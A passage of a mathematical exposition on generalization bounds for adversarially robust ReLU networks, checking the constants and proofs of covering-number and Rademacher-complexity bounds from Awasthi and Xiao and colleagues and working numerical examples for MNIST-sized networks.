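The rest is Massart's lemma. With these resolutions, the basic estimate for covering a ball gives a factor of $6\sqrt n$ per dimension for both balls. If $k$ counts all the weights in the network, the finite class has at most $(6\sqrt n)^k$ members. Each has size at most $c$, so its complexity is at most

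$$c\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(6\sqrt n)}{n}}=c\sqrt{\frac{k\log(36n)}{n}}.$$

The attack changes almost nothing in this calculation except that it replaces $B_r$ by $B_r+\varepsilon$. The dependence on $d$ and $h_1$ comes from counting grid points and would be there even with $\varepsilon=0$.

### Checking the constants

The theorem's main statement has $\log 36$, which would make the bound fall as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, but the appendix has $\log(9n)$. Neither matches the last line of the proof, which contains $2\log(6\sqrt n)=\log(36n)$.

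The count of weights is also wrong. The vector $u$ has one entry per neuron, so its cover needs the exponent $h_1$, but the proof uses $d$. The correct total is $k=h_1d+h_1=h_1(d+1)$, whereas the theorem has $d(h_1+1)$. The difference, $d-h_1$, is tiny compared with $dh_1$ unless the network has very few neurons. For networks with more neurons than inputs, the correction makes the bound slightly larger.

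Applying Dudley's integral to the same two covers removes the $\log n$, replacing $\sqrt{\log(36n)}$ with a constant. Xiao and colleagues point out that their bound for deep networks also keeps $\sqrt{dh_1}$ and has no logarithm when applied to two layers. But the constant from the integral is about 11.1, while $\sqrt{\log(36n)}$ is only 3.8 at $n=60{,}000$. As with the one-weight class, the bound with the better rate is therefore larger, and it would become the smaller one only with more than $10^{50}$ examples.

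### A worked case

Take $d=784$ and $n=60{,}000$, the input dimension and sample size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Let $h_1=100$, $W=\Lambda=1$, $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, and measure both the weights and the attack in $\ell_2$, so $D=1$. The ceiling on the output is then $c=10.5$.

The corrected cover contains around $10^{248{,}600}$ networks. Massart's lemma uses only the logarithm of this number, but that is still more than nine times the sample size.

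| Bound on the complexity of $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ | Value |
|---|---|
| Theorem 7 with $\log 36$, as in the main statement | 22.9 |
| Theorem 7 with $\log(9n)$, as in the appendix | 43.9 |
| Theorem 7 with $\log(36n)$, as the proof gives | 46.1 |
| The same with the outer weights counted correctly | 45.9 |
| Ceiling on the output, with no theorem at all | 10.5 |

Much coarser grids lower the bound to about 32, which is still above the ceiling of 10.5. Coarsening them further increases the approximation error faster than it reduces the count. With the resolutions used in the proof, the theorem's bound falls to the ceiling at about 1.4 million examples. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and $\phi$ has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound on the robust generalization gap is informative only when the complexity is below one half, which takes roughly 840 million examples.

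Without an attacker, the complexity of the same class does not depend on the number of neurons. Because $\|u\|_1\le\Lambda$, the outer weights that correlate best with given signs $\sigma_i$ put all of $\Lambda$ on a single neuron, and every neuron's weight vector is chosen from the same ball. The contraction lemma then removes $\rho$, and the complexity is at most $2\Lambda WB/\sqrt n$, or about 0.08.

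An attack of radius 0.5 cannot raise the complexity from 0.08 to 46. The network has Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda W=1$, so the attack lowers $yf(x)$ by between 0 and $\Lambda W\varepsilon=0.5$. At worst, the full reduction falls on exactly the examples with $\sigma_i=-1$, about half of the sample. The attack therefore adds at most $\Lambda W\varepsilon/2=0.25$ to the complexity, which brings it to at most 0.33.

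This two-line argument gives a bound about 140 times smaller than Theorem 7's. However, the 0.25 does not shrink as the number of examples grows, and neither did the remainders from peeling and the triangle inequality. Theorem 7's bound does tend to zero, and in this case it becomes the smaller of the two at about 3.5 billion examples. The theorem therefore shows that, in principle, the worst-case loss of these networks can be learned from enough data at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, but it does not describe a network trained on 60,000 images.

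An existing technique tightens the bound. *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (2023) also covers the inner and outer weights of a two-layer ReLU network, but it first writes the adversarial complexity as the ordinary complexity plus an additional term. If we do the same here, the covers have to handle only the change in output that the attack causes, which is at most 0.5, instead of the whole output, which can reach 10.5. The bound falls from 46 to about 2.4. Most of what remains still comes from the number of weights, because the covers add about 2.2 to the bound for a change that can contribute at most 0.25.

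### What the norms cost, and what the weights cost

The factor $D$ appears because Hölder's inequality uses the $p^*$-norm of the perturbed input, while the theorem uses the $r$-norm for inputs and perturbations. If $1/p+1/r\ge1$, converting between the norms adds no factor. Otherwise the attacker can exploit weights that are spread evenly over the input coordinates. For example, a weight vector with all $d$ entries equal to $d^{-1/p}$ has $p$-norm 1, and an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can change its inner product with $x$ by $\varepsilon d^{\,1-1/p-1/r}$.

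For an $\ell_\infty$ attack on 784 pixels, bounding the hidden weights in $\ell_2$ gives $D=28$, and bounding them in $\ell_1$ gives $D=1$. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the regulariser should use a norm with $p\le r^*$, where $r^*$ is the dual of the attack norm. This advice is well supported for linear classifiers, where they prove a lower bound with the same power of $d$. But changing the norm also changes $W$, because a weight vector of $\ell_2$ norm 1 can have $\ell_1$ norm as large as 28. The smaller $D$ therefore helps only if the network can perform well with weights concentrated on few inputs.

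Theorem 7 is also a little looser than necessary because $D$ multiplies the data norm as well as the attack radius. Suppose pixels lie between 0 and 1, the inputs have Euclidean length at most 10, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack has radius 0.1. With $p=2$, the theorem uses $28\times(1+0.1)=30.8$ as the size of a perturbed input. Bounding the input and the perturbation separately gives $10+28\times0.1=12.8$.

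The bound also depends on $\sqrt{dh_1}$, whatever the choice of norm. Awasthi and colleagues call the dependence on the number of neurons "problematic", because a wider network then needs a much larger sample. The case of one neuron shows that some of the $\sqrt{dh_1}$ comes from the method. With outer weight 1, the worst-case value of a single ReLU neuron under attack is $y\max(w\cdot x-\varepsilon y\|w\|_{r^*},0)$. Awasthi and colleagues use this formula to derive a bound without a grid, in which the attack adds at most $\varepsilon WD/(2\sqrt n)$ to the complexity of a linear class. With the numbers above, that bound is 0.042, while the two-cover argument for one neuron gives 4.6.

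The closed form also shows that the two labels affect the single-neuron bound differently. The bound includes every negative example but omits positive examples with $\|x\|_r\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can always switch the neuron off on those. In the full network the attacker's best input depends on all the neurons together, so the trick of putting all of $\Lambda$ on one neuron no longer works. Nobody has shown that the dependence on $\sqrt{dh_1}$ is necessary, and the lower bound that Xiao and colleagues prove for their own class does not involve the width.

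### The shape of the best attack on a ReLU network

The second argument gives up the grid and studies the attack itself. Write the perturbed input as $x+\varepsilon s$ with $\|s\|_r\le1$, and absorb the label into the outer weights. The attacker then minimises

$$\sum_ju_j\max\big(w_j\cdot(x+\varepsilon s),0\big).$$

By Theorem 8, if $\|x\|_r\ge\varepsilon$ or the network has fewer neurons than input dimensions, the minimum is attained by some attack that uses the whole budget, $\|s\|_r=1$. Otherwise, it is attained either by such an attack or by $s=-x/\varepsilon$, which turns the input into zero.

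The hyperplanes $w_j\cdot x'=0$ divide the input space into regions, and inside each region the same neurons are active and the network is linear. A linear function has a minimum in the interior of a region only if it is constant there, in which case we can move to the edge of the region without changing the value. On the edge, $w_j\cdot x'=0$ for some neuron $j$. The network is also piecewise linear on that hyperplane, so we can repeat the step until we reach either the boundary of the attack ball or a point where $d$ independent hyperplanes meet. The neurons have no bias terms, so all these hyperplanes pass through the origin, and $d$ independent ones meet only at $x'=0$. The attacker can reach that point only if $\|x\|_r\le\varepsilon$.

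Theorem 9 describes the attack further. At the optimum, let $P$, $Z$ and $N$ be the sets of neurons whose input $w_j\cdot(x+\varepsilon s^*)$ is positive, zero and negative. For an $\ell_2$ attack on an input with $\|x\|_2\ge\varepsilon$ and some neuron in $P$,

$$s^*=-\sqrt{1-\frac{\|\Pi_Zx\|_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}}\;\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}-\frac{\Pi_Zx}{\varepsilon},\qquad v=(I-\Pi_Z)\sum_{j\in P}u_jw_j,$$

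where $\Pi_Z$ projects onto the span of the weight vectors in $Z$. The last term brings the neurons in $Z$ exactly to zero. The attacker spends the rest of the budget moving against the combined weights of the active neurons, in the directions that leave $Z$ undisturbed.

A network with two hidden neurons, with weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and outer weights 1, outputs 5.1 at $x=(0.1,5)$. With label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the best attack moves the input by $(-0.1,-0.995)$, which lowers the output to about 4.005. This attack brings the first neuron's input to exactly 0 and uses the rest of the allowed perturbation to reduce the second neuron's output. Perturbing only the second neuron's input would lower the network's output to 4.1.

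### Counting sign patterns

If $Z$ is empty, the formula simplifies to $s^*=-v/\|v\|_2$ with $v=\sum_{j\in P}u_jw_j$, which does not contain $x$. All examples with the same label and the same pattern of active neurons then receive the same perturbation. The network is a linear function of the input plus a constant on each such group. For linear functions, the random signs cancel as they do without an attacker.

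For fixed weights, the patterns $(P,Z,N)$ sort the sample into groups. Let $\Pi^*_S$ be the largest number of groups that any choice of weights produces, and let $C^*_S$ be the number of different ways of sorting the sample as the weights vary. Theorem 10 covers $r$-norm attacks with $1<r<\infty$ on samples with $\|x_i\|_r\ge\varepsilon$. For $p=r=2$ it reads

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{\Lambda W(B+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\;C^*_S\sqrt{\Pi^*_S}.$$

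The square root comes from adding up the groups. A group of $m$ examples contributes about $\sqrt m\,(B+\varepsilon)$ to the sum. The total is largest when the groups are equal in size, which gives $\sqrt{n\Pi^*_S}\,(B+\varepsilon)$. The factor $C^*_S$ comes from the supremum. Both the weights and the sorting may depend on the random signs, so the proof adds up the bounds for all sortings.

That addition can make the bound much larger. Suppose the sample contains 399 mutually perpendicular inputs of length 10, all with label $+1$, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. A single neuron with a weight vector of length 1 can have inner product $+10/\sqrt{399}\approx0.5006$ with any chosen subset of them and $-0.5006$ with the others, and an attack of radius 0.5 cannot reverse either sign. Every subset is therefore possible, and $C^*_S$ is at least $2^{398}$, or more than $10^{119}$. Awasthi and colleagues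 give no bound on $C^*_S$.

The bound can be partly repaired. For any one sorting, the sum over groups stays close to its mean, by the same kind of concentration that underlies Massart's lemma. Using this instead of adding everything up replaces $C^*_S\sqrt{\Pi^*_S}$ by $\sqrt{\Pi^*_S}+\sqrt{2\log C^*_S}$. It remains to show that $\log C^*_S$ does not grow with the number of weights. If it does, the second term brings back the factor $\sqrt{dh_1}$.

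The proof has another gap when $Z$ is not empty. It assigns one perturbation to each group, but the formula for $s^*$ contains $\Pi_Zx$, which can differ between inputs in the same group. In the example with two neurons, the inputs $(0.1,5)$ and $(0.2,5)$ have the same pattern, but the best attack is $(-0.1,-0.995)$ for the first and $(-0.2,-0.980)$ for the second.

### What the growth bound rests on

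Awasthi and colleagues focus on $\Pi^*_S$. They define the ε-adversarial growth function as the number of distinct patterns that the sample produces for fixed hidden weights. This reverses the usual roles, because the weight vectors are the points to be labelled and each training example labels them as active or inactive. The sample "ε-adversarially shatters" a set of neurons if, for every subset, some example activates exactly the neurons in that subset.

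Without an attacker, $d$ limits how many weight vectors the examples can shatter. The attack might impose a tighter limit, because an active neuron needs a margin to stay active after the attacker perturbs the input, and inputs of bounded length cannot provide that margin for too many neurons in every combination of active and inactive. If the sample can shatter at most $t$ neurons, and no neuron is ever at zero, then an argument like Sauer's lemma (the standard way to count patterns from a limit on shattering) gives at most $\sum_{i\le t}\binom{h_1}{i}$ patterns. The paper claims that $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ under certain assumptions, so that $\Pi^*_S\le h_1^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ for any $n$ and $d$.

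The limit on $t$ is proved only in a special case, in which the attack is in $\ell_2$, the hidden weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length at least $w_{\min}$, and all outer weights equal 1. For $p=2$, with the Frobenius norm of the shattered weights at most $\tau$, the result is

$$t\le\frac{4\tau^2B^2}{\varepsilon^2w_{\min}^2}.$$

The lemma and its proof have three problems. A ReLU network whose outer weights are all 1 never outputs a negative number, so it cannot predict the label $-1$. The proof takes perpendicular weights to imply that $Z$ is empty, but the two neurons above are perpendicular and the first is exactly at zero. And for $p=2$ the conclusion doesn't depend on the attack. If $t$ vectors each have length at least $w_{\min}$, the square of their Frobenius norm is at least $tw_{\min}^2$, so $t\le\tau^2/w_{\min}^2$ follows from the assumed bounds on the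 weights alone. With $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lemma's bound is 1,600 times weaker than this. For $p<2$ the lemma measures the weights in a different norm, and its bound can be nontrivial.

Even a correct bound of this form would be useful only for very small $t$. A sample of $n$ examples can produce at most $n$ patterns, and with $n$ patterns the bound in Theorem 10 no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. With 100 neurons, $t=2$ allows 5,051 patterns, but $t=3$ allows 166,751, far more than a sample of 60,000 examples can produce.

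Awasthi and colleagues suggest the growth function as a direction for further work, but no one appears to have published a complete proof. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) still list Theorem 10 as a width-independent bound that requires additional assumptions. Their own bound depends logarithmically on width and dimension, but it uses a different kind of cover and different limits on the weights.

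## How does covering the weights bound a network of any depth?

The weight cover that worked for one hidden layer extends to any number of layers. Xiao and colleagues proved this in a November 2022 preprint, which gave the first direct bound for deep networks and was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. The proof puts a grid on each layer's weights, replaces a network's layers with grid points one at a time, and adds up the errors. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, but grows with the number of weights. For a small three-layer network trained on 60,000 examples, it is about 6,300.

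### Swapping one layer at a time

Let layer $j$ have $h_j$ outputs, with $h_0=d$ and, in the binary case, $h_l=1$. The matrix $W_j$ has $h_jh_{j-1}$ entries. Let $M=M_1M_2\cdots M_l$ be the product of the norm bounds. We start with an $\ell_2$ attack, so every perturbed input has Euclidean length at most $\bar B=B+\varepsilon$.

For each layer, choose a finite set of matrices such that every allowed $W_j$ lies within Frobenius distance $\delta_j$ of one of them. The chosen matrices must themselves have norm at most $M_j$. Replacing every $W_j$ in a network $f$ by its nearest grid point $\hat W_j$ gives a network $\hat f$. There is then a common input $\bar x$, the intermediate adversarial example, at which

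$$|\tilde\ell_f(x,y)-\tilde\ell_{\hat f}(x,y)|\le L_\phi\,|f(\bar x)-\hat f(\bar x)|.$$

The input $\bar x$ depends on both networks, but both are now fixed, so we can treat $\bar x$ as fixed for the rest of the argument.

To get from $f$ to $\hat f$, let $g_j$ be the network with grid matrices in its first $j$ layers and the original matrices above them. For three layers the sequence is

$$\begin{aligned}
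g_0(x)&=W_3\,\rho(W_2\,\rho(W_1x))=f(x),\\
g_1(x)&=W_3\,\rho(W_2\,\rho(\hat W_1x)),\\
g_2(x)&=W_3\,\rho(\hat W_2\,\rho(\hat W_1x)),\\
g_3(x)&=\hat W_3\,\rho(\hat W_2\,\rho(\hat W_1x))=\hat f(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The total difference telescopes:

$$f(\bar x)-\hat f(\bar x)=\sum_{j=1}^l\big[g_{j-1}(\bar x)-g_j(\bar x)\big].$$

The networks $g_{j-1}$ and $g_j$ differ only in layer $j$. Below it they have the same grid matrices, so the same vector $v$ enters layer $j$ in both. Its length is at most $M_1\cdots M_{j-1}\bar B$, because each layer stretches a vector by at most its norm bound and ReLU never lengthens one. The two versions of layer $j$ then send $v$ to points at most $\delta_j\|v\|_2$ apart. The remaining layers are again the same in both networks and can widen this gap by a factor of at most $M_{j+1}\cdots M_l$. Hence

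$$|g_{j-1}(\bar x)-g_j(\bar x)|\le\bar B\,\delta_j\prod_{i\ne j}M_i=M\bar B\,\frac{\delta_j}{M_j}.$$

An error in one layer is therefore multiplied by the norms of all the other layers. Suppose three layers have norm bounds 1, 2 and 4, and $\bar B=10.5$. An error of 0.01 in the first matrix can change the output by as much as 0.84, while the same error in the third can change it by at most 0.21. The bound on the change is proportional to the relative error $\delta_j/M_j$.

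Adding the layers gives Lemma 6 of Xiao and colleagues. With

$$\zeta=L_\phi M\bar B\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{\delta_j}{M_j},$$

the adversarial loss class satisfies

$$\log\mathcal N(\tilde{\mathcal H},\zeta)\le\sum_{j=1}^l\log\mathcal N\big(\{W_j:\|W_j\|_F\le M_j\},\delta_j\big).$$

The right-hand side involves only balls of matrices, not the training inputs or the attacker's choices. The lemma therefore avoids the circularity that rules out the layer-by-layer cover of Bartlett and colleagues.

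Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, had used the same layer-by-layer replacement for ordinary losses. The adversarial case adds only the choice of $\bar x$, and the proof uses nothing about $\bar x$ except its length. The argument is therefore general, but it is also wasteful because, with $B=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it gives the same cover for an attacker who can move each image by 0.5 as for one who can replace it with any vector of length up to 10.5.

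### From the grid to Theorem 7

It remains to choose the resolutions and count. Xiao and colleagues give each layer an equal share of the error, $\delta_j=M_j\zeta/(lL_\phi M\bar B)$. By the basic estimate for covering a ball, layer $j$ needs at most $(3M_j/\delta_j)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$ grid points. The ratio $3M_j/\delta_j$ is the same for every layer, so the logarithms add up to

$$\log\mathcal N(\tilde{\mathcal H},\zeta)\le k\,\log\frac{3lL_\phi M\bar B}{\zeta},\qquad k=\sum_{j=1}^lh_jh_{j-1}.$$

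Here $k$ is simply the number of weights in the network.

Dudley's integral turns the count into a complexity bound. Each network's output is at most $M\bar B$ in absolute value at any input the attacker can reach. By the lemma on intermediate adversarial examples, the adversarial losses of two networks therefore differ by at most $2L_\phi M\bar B$. Subtracting one fixed member from every function in the class leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so we can take $c=2L_\phi M\bar B$ as the largest size and integrate up to half of it. With $t=\zeta/(L_\phi M\bar B)$, the integral bound becomes

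$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{12L_\phi M\bar B\sqrt k}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log\frac{3l}{t}}\,dt.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last integral is at most $\sqrt{\log(3l)+1}$, which is less than $2\sqrt{\log(3l)}$ whenever $l\ge2$. This yields Theorem 7 of Xiao and colleagues for $\ell_2$ attacks:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{24\,L_\phi\,(B+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^lh_jh_{j-1}\,\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^lM_j.$$

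The published proof uses a diameter of $4L_\phi M\bar B$, twice what is needed, so its last step gives a constant of 48 instead of the stated 24. Comparing two members of the class directly, as above, gives 24.

Width enters only through the number of weights. If every layer has width at most $h$, then $k\le lh^2$, and the bound is of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\;\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

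Depth affects the bound in three ways. More layers mean more weights, which contributes a factor of $\sqrt l$. The layers also split the permitted error, so each layer's grid must be finer, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log(3l)}$. Finally, each layer multiplies the bound by its own norm bound $M_j$, which is usually the largest effect. Ten layers with $M_j = 2$ contribute a factor of 1,024, compared with about 5.8 from $\sqrt{l\log(3l)}$.

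The attack radius appears only in $B+\varepsilon$, the greatest length of a perturbed input.

Splitting the error equally between layers is convenient but not optimal. A layer with many weights should have a coarser grid, because refining its grid increases the count more. The best split makes the relative error $\delta_j/M_j$ proportional to the number of weights in the layer. This replaces the $\log l$ in the count with the entropy of the layers' shares of the weights, which is smaller unless all layers have the same number of weights.

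### Other attack norms

For an $\ell_p$ attack, the theorem measures the inputs in the same norm as the attack. If $B_p$ bounds $\|x_i\|_p$, the factor $B+\varepsilon$ becomes

$$\max\{1,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\}\,(B_p+\varepsilon).$$

The maximum has the same role here as $D$ does in the bound for one hidden layer. It equals 1 for $p\le2$ and grows to $\sqrt d$ at $p=\infty$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

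The factor of 55 again multiplies the data norm as well as the attack radius, and $B_\infty$ is usually much smaller than $B$, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack doesn't make the bound 55 times larger. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues keep $B$ as a Euclidean length and convert only $\varepsilon$, which gives $B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, no training image has Euclidean norm above 30, and $\varepsilon=8/255$, this is 31.7, compared with 57.2 in Theorem 7. The attack then raises the bound by about 6%.

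Theorem 8 avoids the conversion by measuring the layers differently. It bounds the $(1,\infty)$-norm of each matrix, which in the proof means the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This norm controls how far a matrix can stretch the largest coordinate of a vector:

$$\|Wv\|_\infty\le\|W\|_{1,\infty}\,\|v\|_\infty.$$

The swapping argument can then run entirely in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the only input size it needs is $\|\bar x\|_\infty$. A vector's largest coordinate never exceeds its $p$-norm, for any $p\ge1$, so $\|\bar x\|_\infty\le B_p+\varepsilon$ with no dimension factor. The number of grid points doesn't change either. The cover treats each row as a point in an $\ell_1$ ball of dimension $h_{j-1}$, and the $h_j$ rows together bring back the exponent $h_jh_{j-1}$. With $M_j$ now bounding the $(1,\infty)$-norm, Theorem 8 reads

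$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{24\,L_\phi\,(B_p+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^lh_jh_{j-1}\,\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^lM_j.$$

(The printed statement leaves out $L_\phi$, which the proof requires.)

Whether this helps depends on the weights. The identity matrix of size 256 has $(1,\infty)$-norm 1 and Frobenius norm 16, whereas a single row of 256 equal weights has a $(1,\infty)$-norm 16 times its Frobenius norm. For a network with layer widths 784, 256, 256 and 1 and independent Gaussian weights, the product of the $(1,\infty)$-norms is about 17 times the product of the Frobenius norms. This cancels most of the factor of 28 that Theorem 8 removes for an $\ell_\infty$ attack on 784 pixels. The $(1,\infty)$ product was also larger in the trained image classifiers that Xiao and colleagues measured.

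### A three-layer example

Take the same widths, 784, 256, 256 and 1, with every $M_j=2$, $B=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $n=60{,}000$, an $\ell_2$ attack and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1. The network has

$$784\cdot256+256\cdot256+256\cdot1=266{,}496$$

weights, three quarters of them in the first layer. With $\log 9\approx2.197$, Theorem 7 gives

$$\frac{24\times10.5}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\times\sqrt{266{,}496\times2.197}\times8\approx1.029\times765.2\times8\approx6{,}300.$$

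The simplified formula with $h=784$ in place of the actual widths would make this 2.6 times larger.

No network in the class can output more than $8\times10.5=84$, so the complexity is at most 84 without any theorem. Theorem 7 improves on that ceiling only if

$$n>576\,k\log(3l),$$

a condition from which all the norms have cancelled. For three layers it requires about 1,270 training examples per weight, or 337 million for this network. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the theorem says something about the robust generalization gap only when its value is below one half, which takes about 9.5 trillion examples.

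The attack adds little to the bound, since setting $\varepsilon=0$ lowers it only from 6,300 to 6,000. Splitting the error between the layers in the best way lowers it from 6,300 to 5,500. The rest of the proof matters more, because different ways of finishing it give very different bounds from the same grids.

| Bound on the complexity in the three-layer example | Value |
|---|---|
| Theorem 7 | 6,300 |
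| Dudley's integral, centred on the zero network and evaluated exactly | 2,080 |
| Massart's lemma at the best single resolution | 455 |
| Dudley's integral, for a loss between 0 and 1 | 19 |
| Massart's lemma at the best single resolution, for a loss between 0 and 1 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary complexity plus the largest effect of the attack, with no cover | 3.0 |
| Ceiling for a loss between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |

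The bound in the second row comes from comparing every network with the one whose weights are all zero. The adversarial losses then lie within $L_\phi M\bar B$ of a constant, which is half the distance used above, so the upper limit of the integral is also halved. Evaluating the integral exactly, instead of bounding it by $2\sqrt{\log(3l)}$, reduces the bound further.

The large drop comes from using the range of the loss. Theorem 7 integrates up to a limit set by how much the networks' outputs can differ, even when the loss can't exceed 1. If we stop at the range of the loss instead, the product of norms survives only inside the logarithm of the covering number. Long and Sedghi obtained this kind of dependence for ordinary training. For convolutional networks with $k$ weights and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the generalization gap is a constant times

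$$\sqrt{\frac{k(\beta+\log\lambda)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $\beta$ adds up how far the layers have moved from their initial values, in spectral norm. Their proof shows that moving the weights by a given distance changes the loss by at most that distance times a constant of order $\lambda e^\beta$, and only the logarithm of this constant enters the bound. They warn that the standard use of Dudley's integral makes the dependence on the constant exponentially worse, which is what happens in Theorem 7.

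The same refinement can be applied to the adversarial loss, because the swapping argument shows that this loss is Lipschitz in the weights, with the same constant as the ordinary loss on inputs of length up to $\bar B$. With the best single resolution, about 6 million examples would then be enough to bring the complexity below one half, instead of 9.5 trillion. Six million is still a hundred times the size of the training set.

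The row without a cover uses the same short argument as for one hidden layer. Golowich and colleagues' result bounds the ordinary complexity by 0.99, and an attack of radius 0.5 can add at most $8\times0.5/2=2$. As before, only the covering bounds tend to zero as the sample grows, but at this sample size none of them is smaller than the bound from the simpler argument.

### Back to two layers

When $l=2$, Theorem 7 applies to the networks that Awasthi and colleagues studied in 2020. Its bound has the same factor $\sqrt{h_1d}$ as theirs, up to lower-order terms, but avoids their $\sqrt{\log n}$ by using Dudley's integral instead of a single grid.

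For ReLU networks with weights measured in $\ell_2$, the two theorems cover the same functions whenever $\Lambda W=M_1M_2$, although they bound the weights differently. Awasthi and colleagues bound the sum of the outer weights' absolute values by $\Lambda$ and the length of each neuron's weight vector by $W$, while Xiao and colleagues bound two Frobenius norms by $M_1$ and $M_2$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Because of this rescaling, each class restricts its functions only through $\sum_j|u_j|\|w_j\|_2$, which can take any value up to the product of the two bounds.

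The comparison is therefore fair, and Xiao and colleagues call their bound "strictly tighter", which is true of its dependence on $n$. But in the worked case with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, Theorem 7 gives 386, while the corrected version of the earlier bound gives 46. The constant in Theorem 7, $24\sqrt{\log6}$, is about 32, and $\sqrt{\log(36n)}$ does not reach 32 until $n$ exceeds $10^{446}$.

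### A count of parameters

The proof uses the facts that ReLU maps zero to zero and never moves two numbers further apart. The general theorem therefore allows any Lipschitz activation function that maps zero to zero, with an extra factor of $L_\rho^{\,l-1}$ if its Lipschitz constant is $L_\rho$. The proof does not use the regions on which a ReLU network is linear, which Awasthi and colleagues tried to exploit.

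To see what this generality costs, replace ReLU in the three-layer example by the identity function. The network collapses to a single linear function $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2\le8$. Awasthi and colleagues' bound for linear classes under attack is then

$$\frac{8\times10+8\times0.5/2}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx0.33.$$

Theorem 7 still gives 6,300. It counts 266,496 weights even though 784 numbers are enough to describe any function in the class.

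The norms do little to reduce this count, because a ball in $k$ dimensions needs about $(3M_j/\delta_j)^k$ points whichever norm defines it. We can therefore replace the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm throughout. The swapping argument depends only on how much each layer stretches vectors, and the number of grid points stays the same. Xiao and colleagues state the bound in this form in *Bridging the Gap*. The 6,300 in the example also holds for the much larger class of networks whose layers have spectral norm at most 2. For the Gaussian network above, the product of spectral norms is about 80 times smaller than the product of Frobenius norms, which makes the bound smaller by the same factor.

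Restrictions that remove parameters help too. A 256-by-256 matrix of rank 10 has about 5,000 degrees of freedom instead of 65,536. *Bridging the Gap* notes that for matrices of rank $r$ the factor $h$ falls to $\sqrt{rh}$. Convolutional layers benefit even more. A layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. Written as an ordinary matrix acting on 32-by-32 feature maps, it has over 4 billion entries, most of them zeros and the rest copies of those weights. Long and Sedghi cover the filters directly, so their count does not depend on the size of the image. Covering the filters directly also works for the adversarial loss.

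For a layer with no such structure, a different kind of cover can be much smaller. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, distinguish parameter counting from Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a matrix by averaging a small number of simple ones. They derive two bounds on the logarithm of a single layer's covering number. For a layer with $k$ weights, data of total norm $\|X\|$ and a bound $b$ on a norm of the weights, these are

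$$\Big\lceil\frac{\|X\|^2b^2}{\zeta^2}\Big\rceil\log(2k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad2k\,\log\Big(1+\Big\lceil\frac{\|X\|^2b^2}{\zeta^2}\Big\rceil\Big).$$

The second bound scales with the number of weights, while the first depends on it only logarithmically but grows much faster as $\zeta$ shrinks. They cross at about $\zeta=\|X\|b/\sqrt{2k}$. For a layer with 65,536 weights, the first bound is smaller at every resolution $\zeta$ coarser than about $\|X\|b/362$, and coarse resolutions account for most of Dudley's integral.

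Bartlett and colleagues' layer-by-layer cover relies on sparsification, which needs the fixed list of inputs that an attack takes away.

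## What is gained by covering the perturbations instead of the weights?

Adding perturbed copies of every training example to the sample restores the fixed list of inputs. Mustafa and colleagues used this idea at ICML 2022 to prove a direct bound for deep networks. The copies increase the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ when the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly when the attacker can only rotate or shear the image. However, the number of weights does not appear in the bound, and the bound contains the product of the layers' spectral norms instead of the product of their Frobenius norms, as in Theorem 7 of Xiao and colleagues.

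### The loss as a function of the perturbation

The attacker now chooses a setting $\omega$ from a set $\Omega$, and a fixed rule $A$ turns the input $x$ into $A(x,\omega)$. For the attacks considered so far, $\Omega$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and $A(x,\omega)=x+\omega$. For a rotation, $\omega$ describes how the image turns.

Fix a network $f$ and an example $(x,y)$. The loss is then a function of the attacker's setting alone,

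$$g_f(\omega)=\ell\big(f(A(x,\omega)),y\big),$$

and the adversarial loss is its maximum. If two networks have functions $g_f$ and $g_{\hat f}$ that differ by at most $\zeta$ at every $\omega$, their maxima also differ by at most $\zeta$. This is Lemma 4.2 of Mustafa and colleagues, and it rests on the same fact about maxima as the intermediate adversarial example.

Checking every $\omega$ is impossible, so Lemma 4.4 adds an assumption: moving $\omega$ by a distance $t$ changes the loss by at most $\lambda t$, for every network in the class and every example. Choose a finite grid $\hat\Omega$ such that every setting in $\Omega$ lies within $\zeta/(2\lambda)$ of a grid point. The extended sample $\hat S$ pairs each training example with each grid point. Now suppose that the losses of $f$ and $\hat f$ differ by at most $\zeta/2$ everywhere on $\hat S$. Then

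$$0\le\max_{\Omega}g_f-\max_{\hat\Omega}g_f\le\frac\zeta2,\qquad\Big|\max_{\hat\Omega}g_f-\max_{\hat\Omega}g_{\hat f}\Big|\le\frac\zeta2.$$

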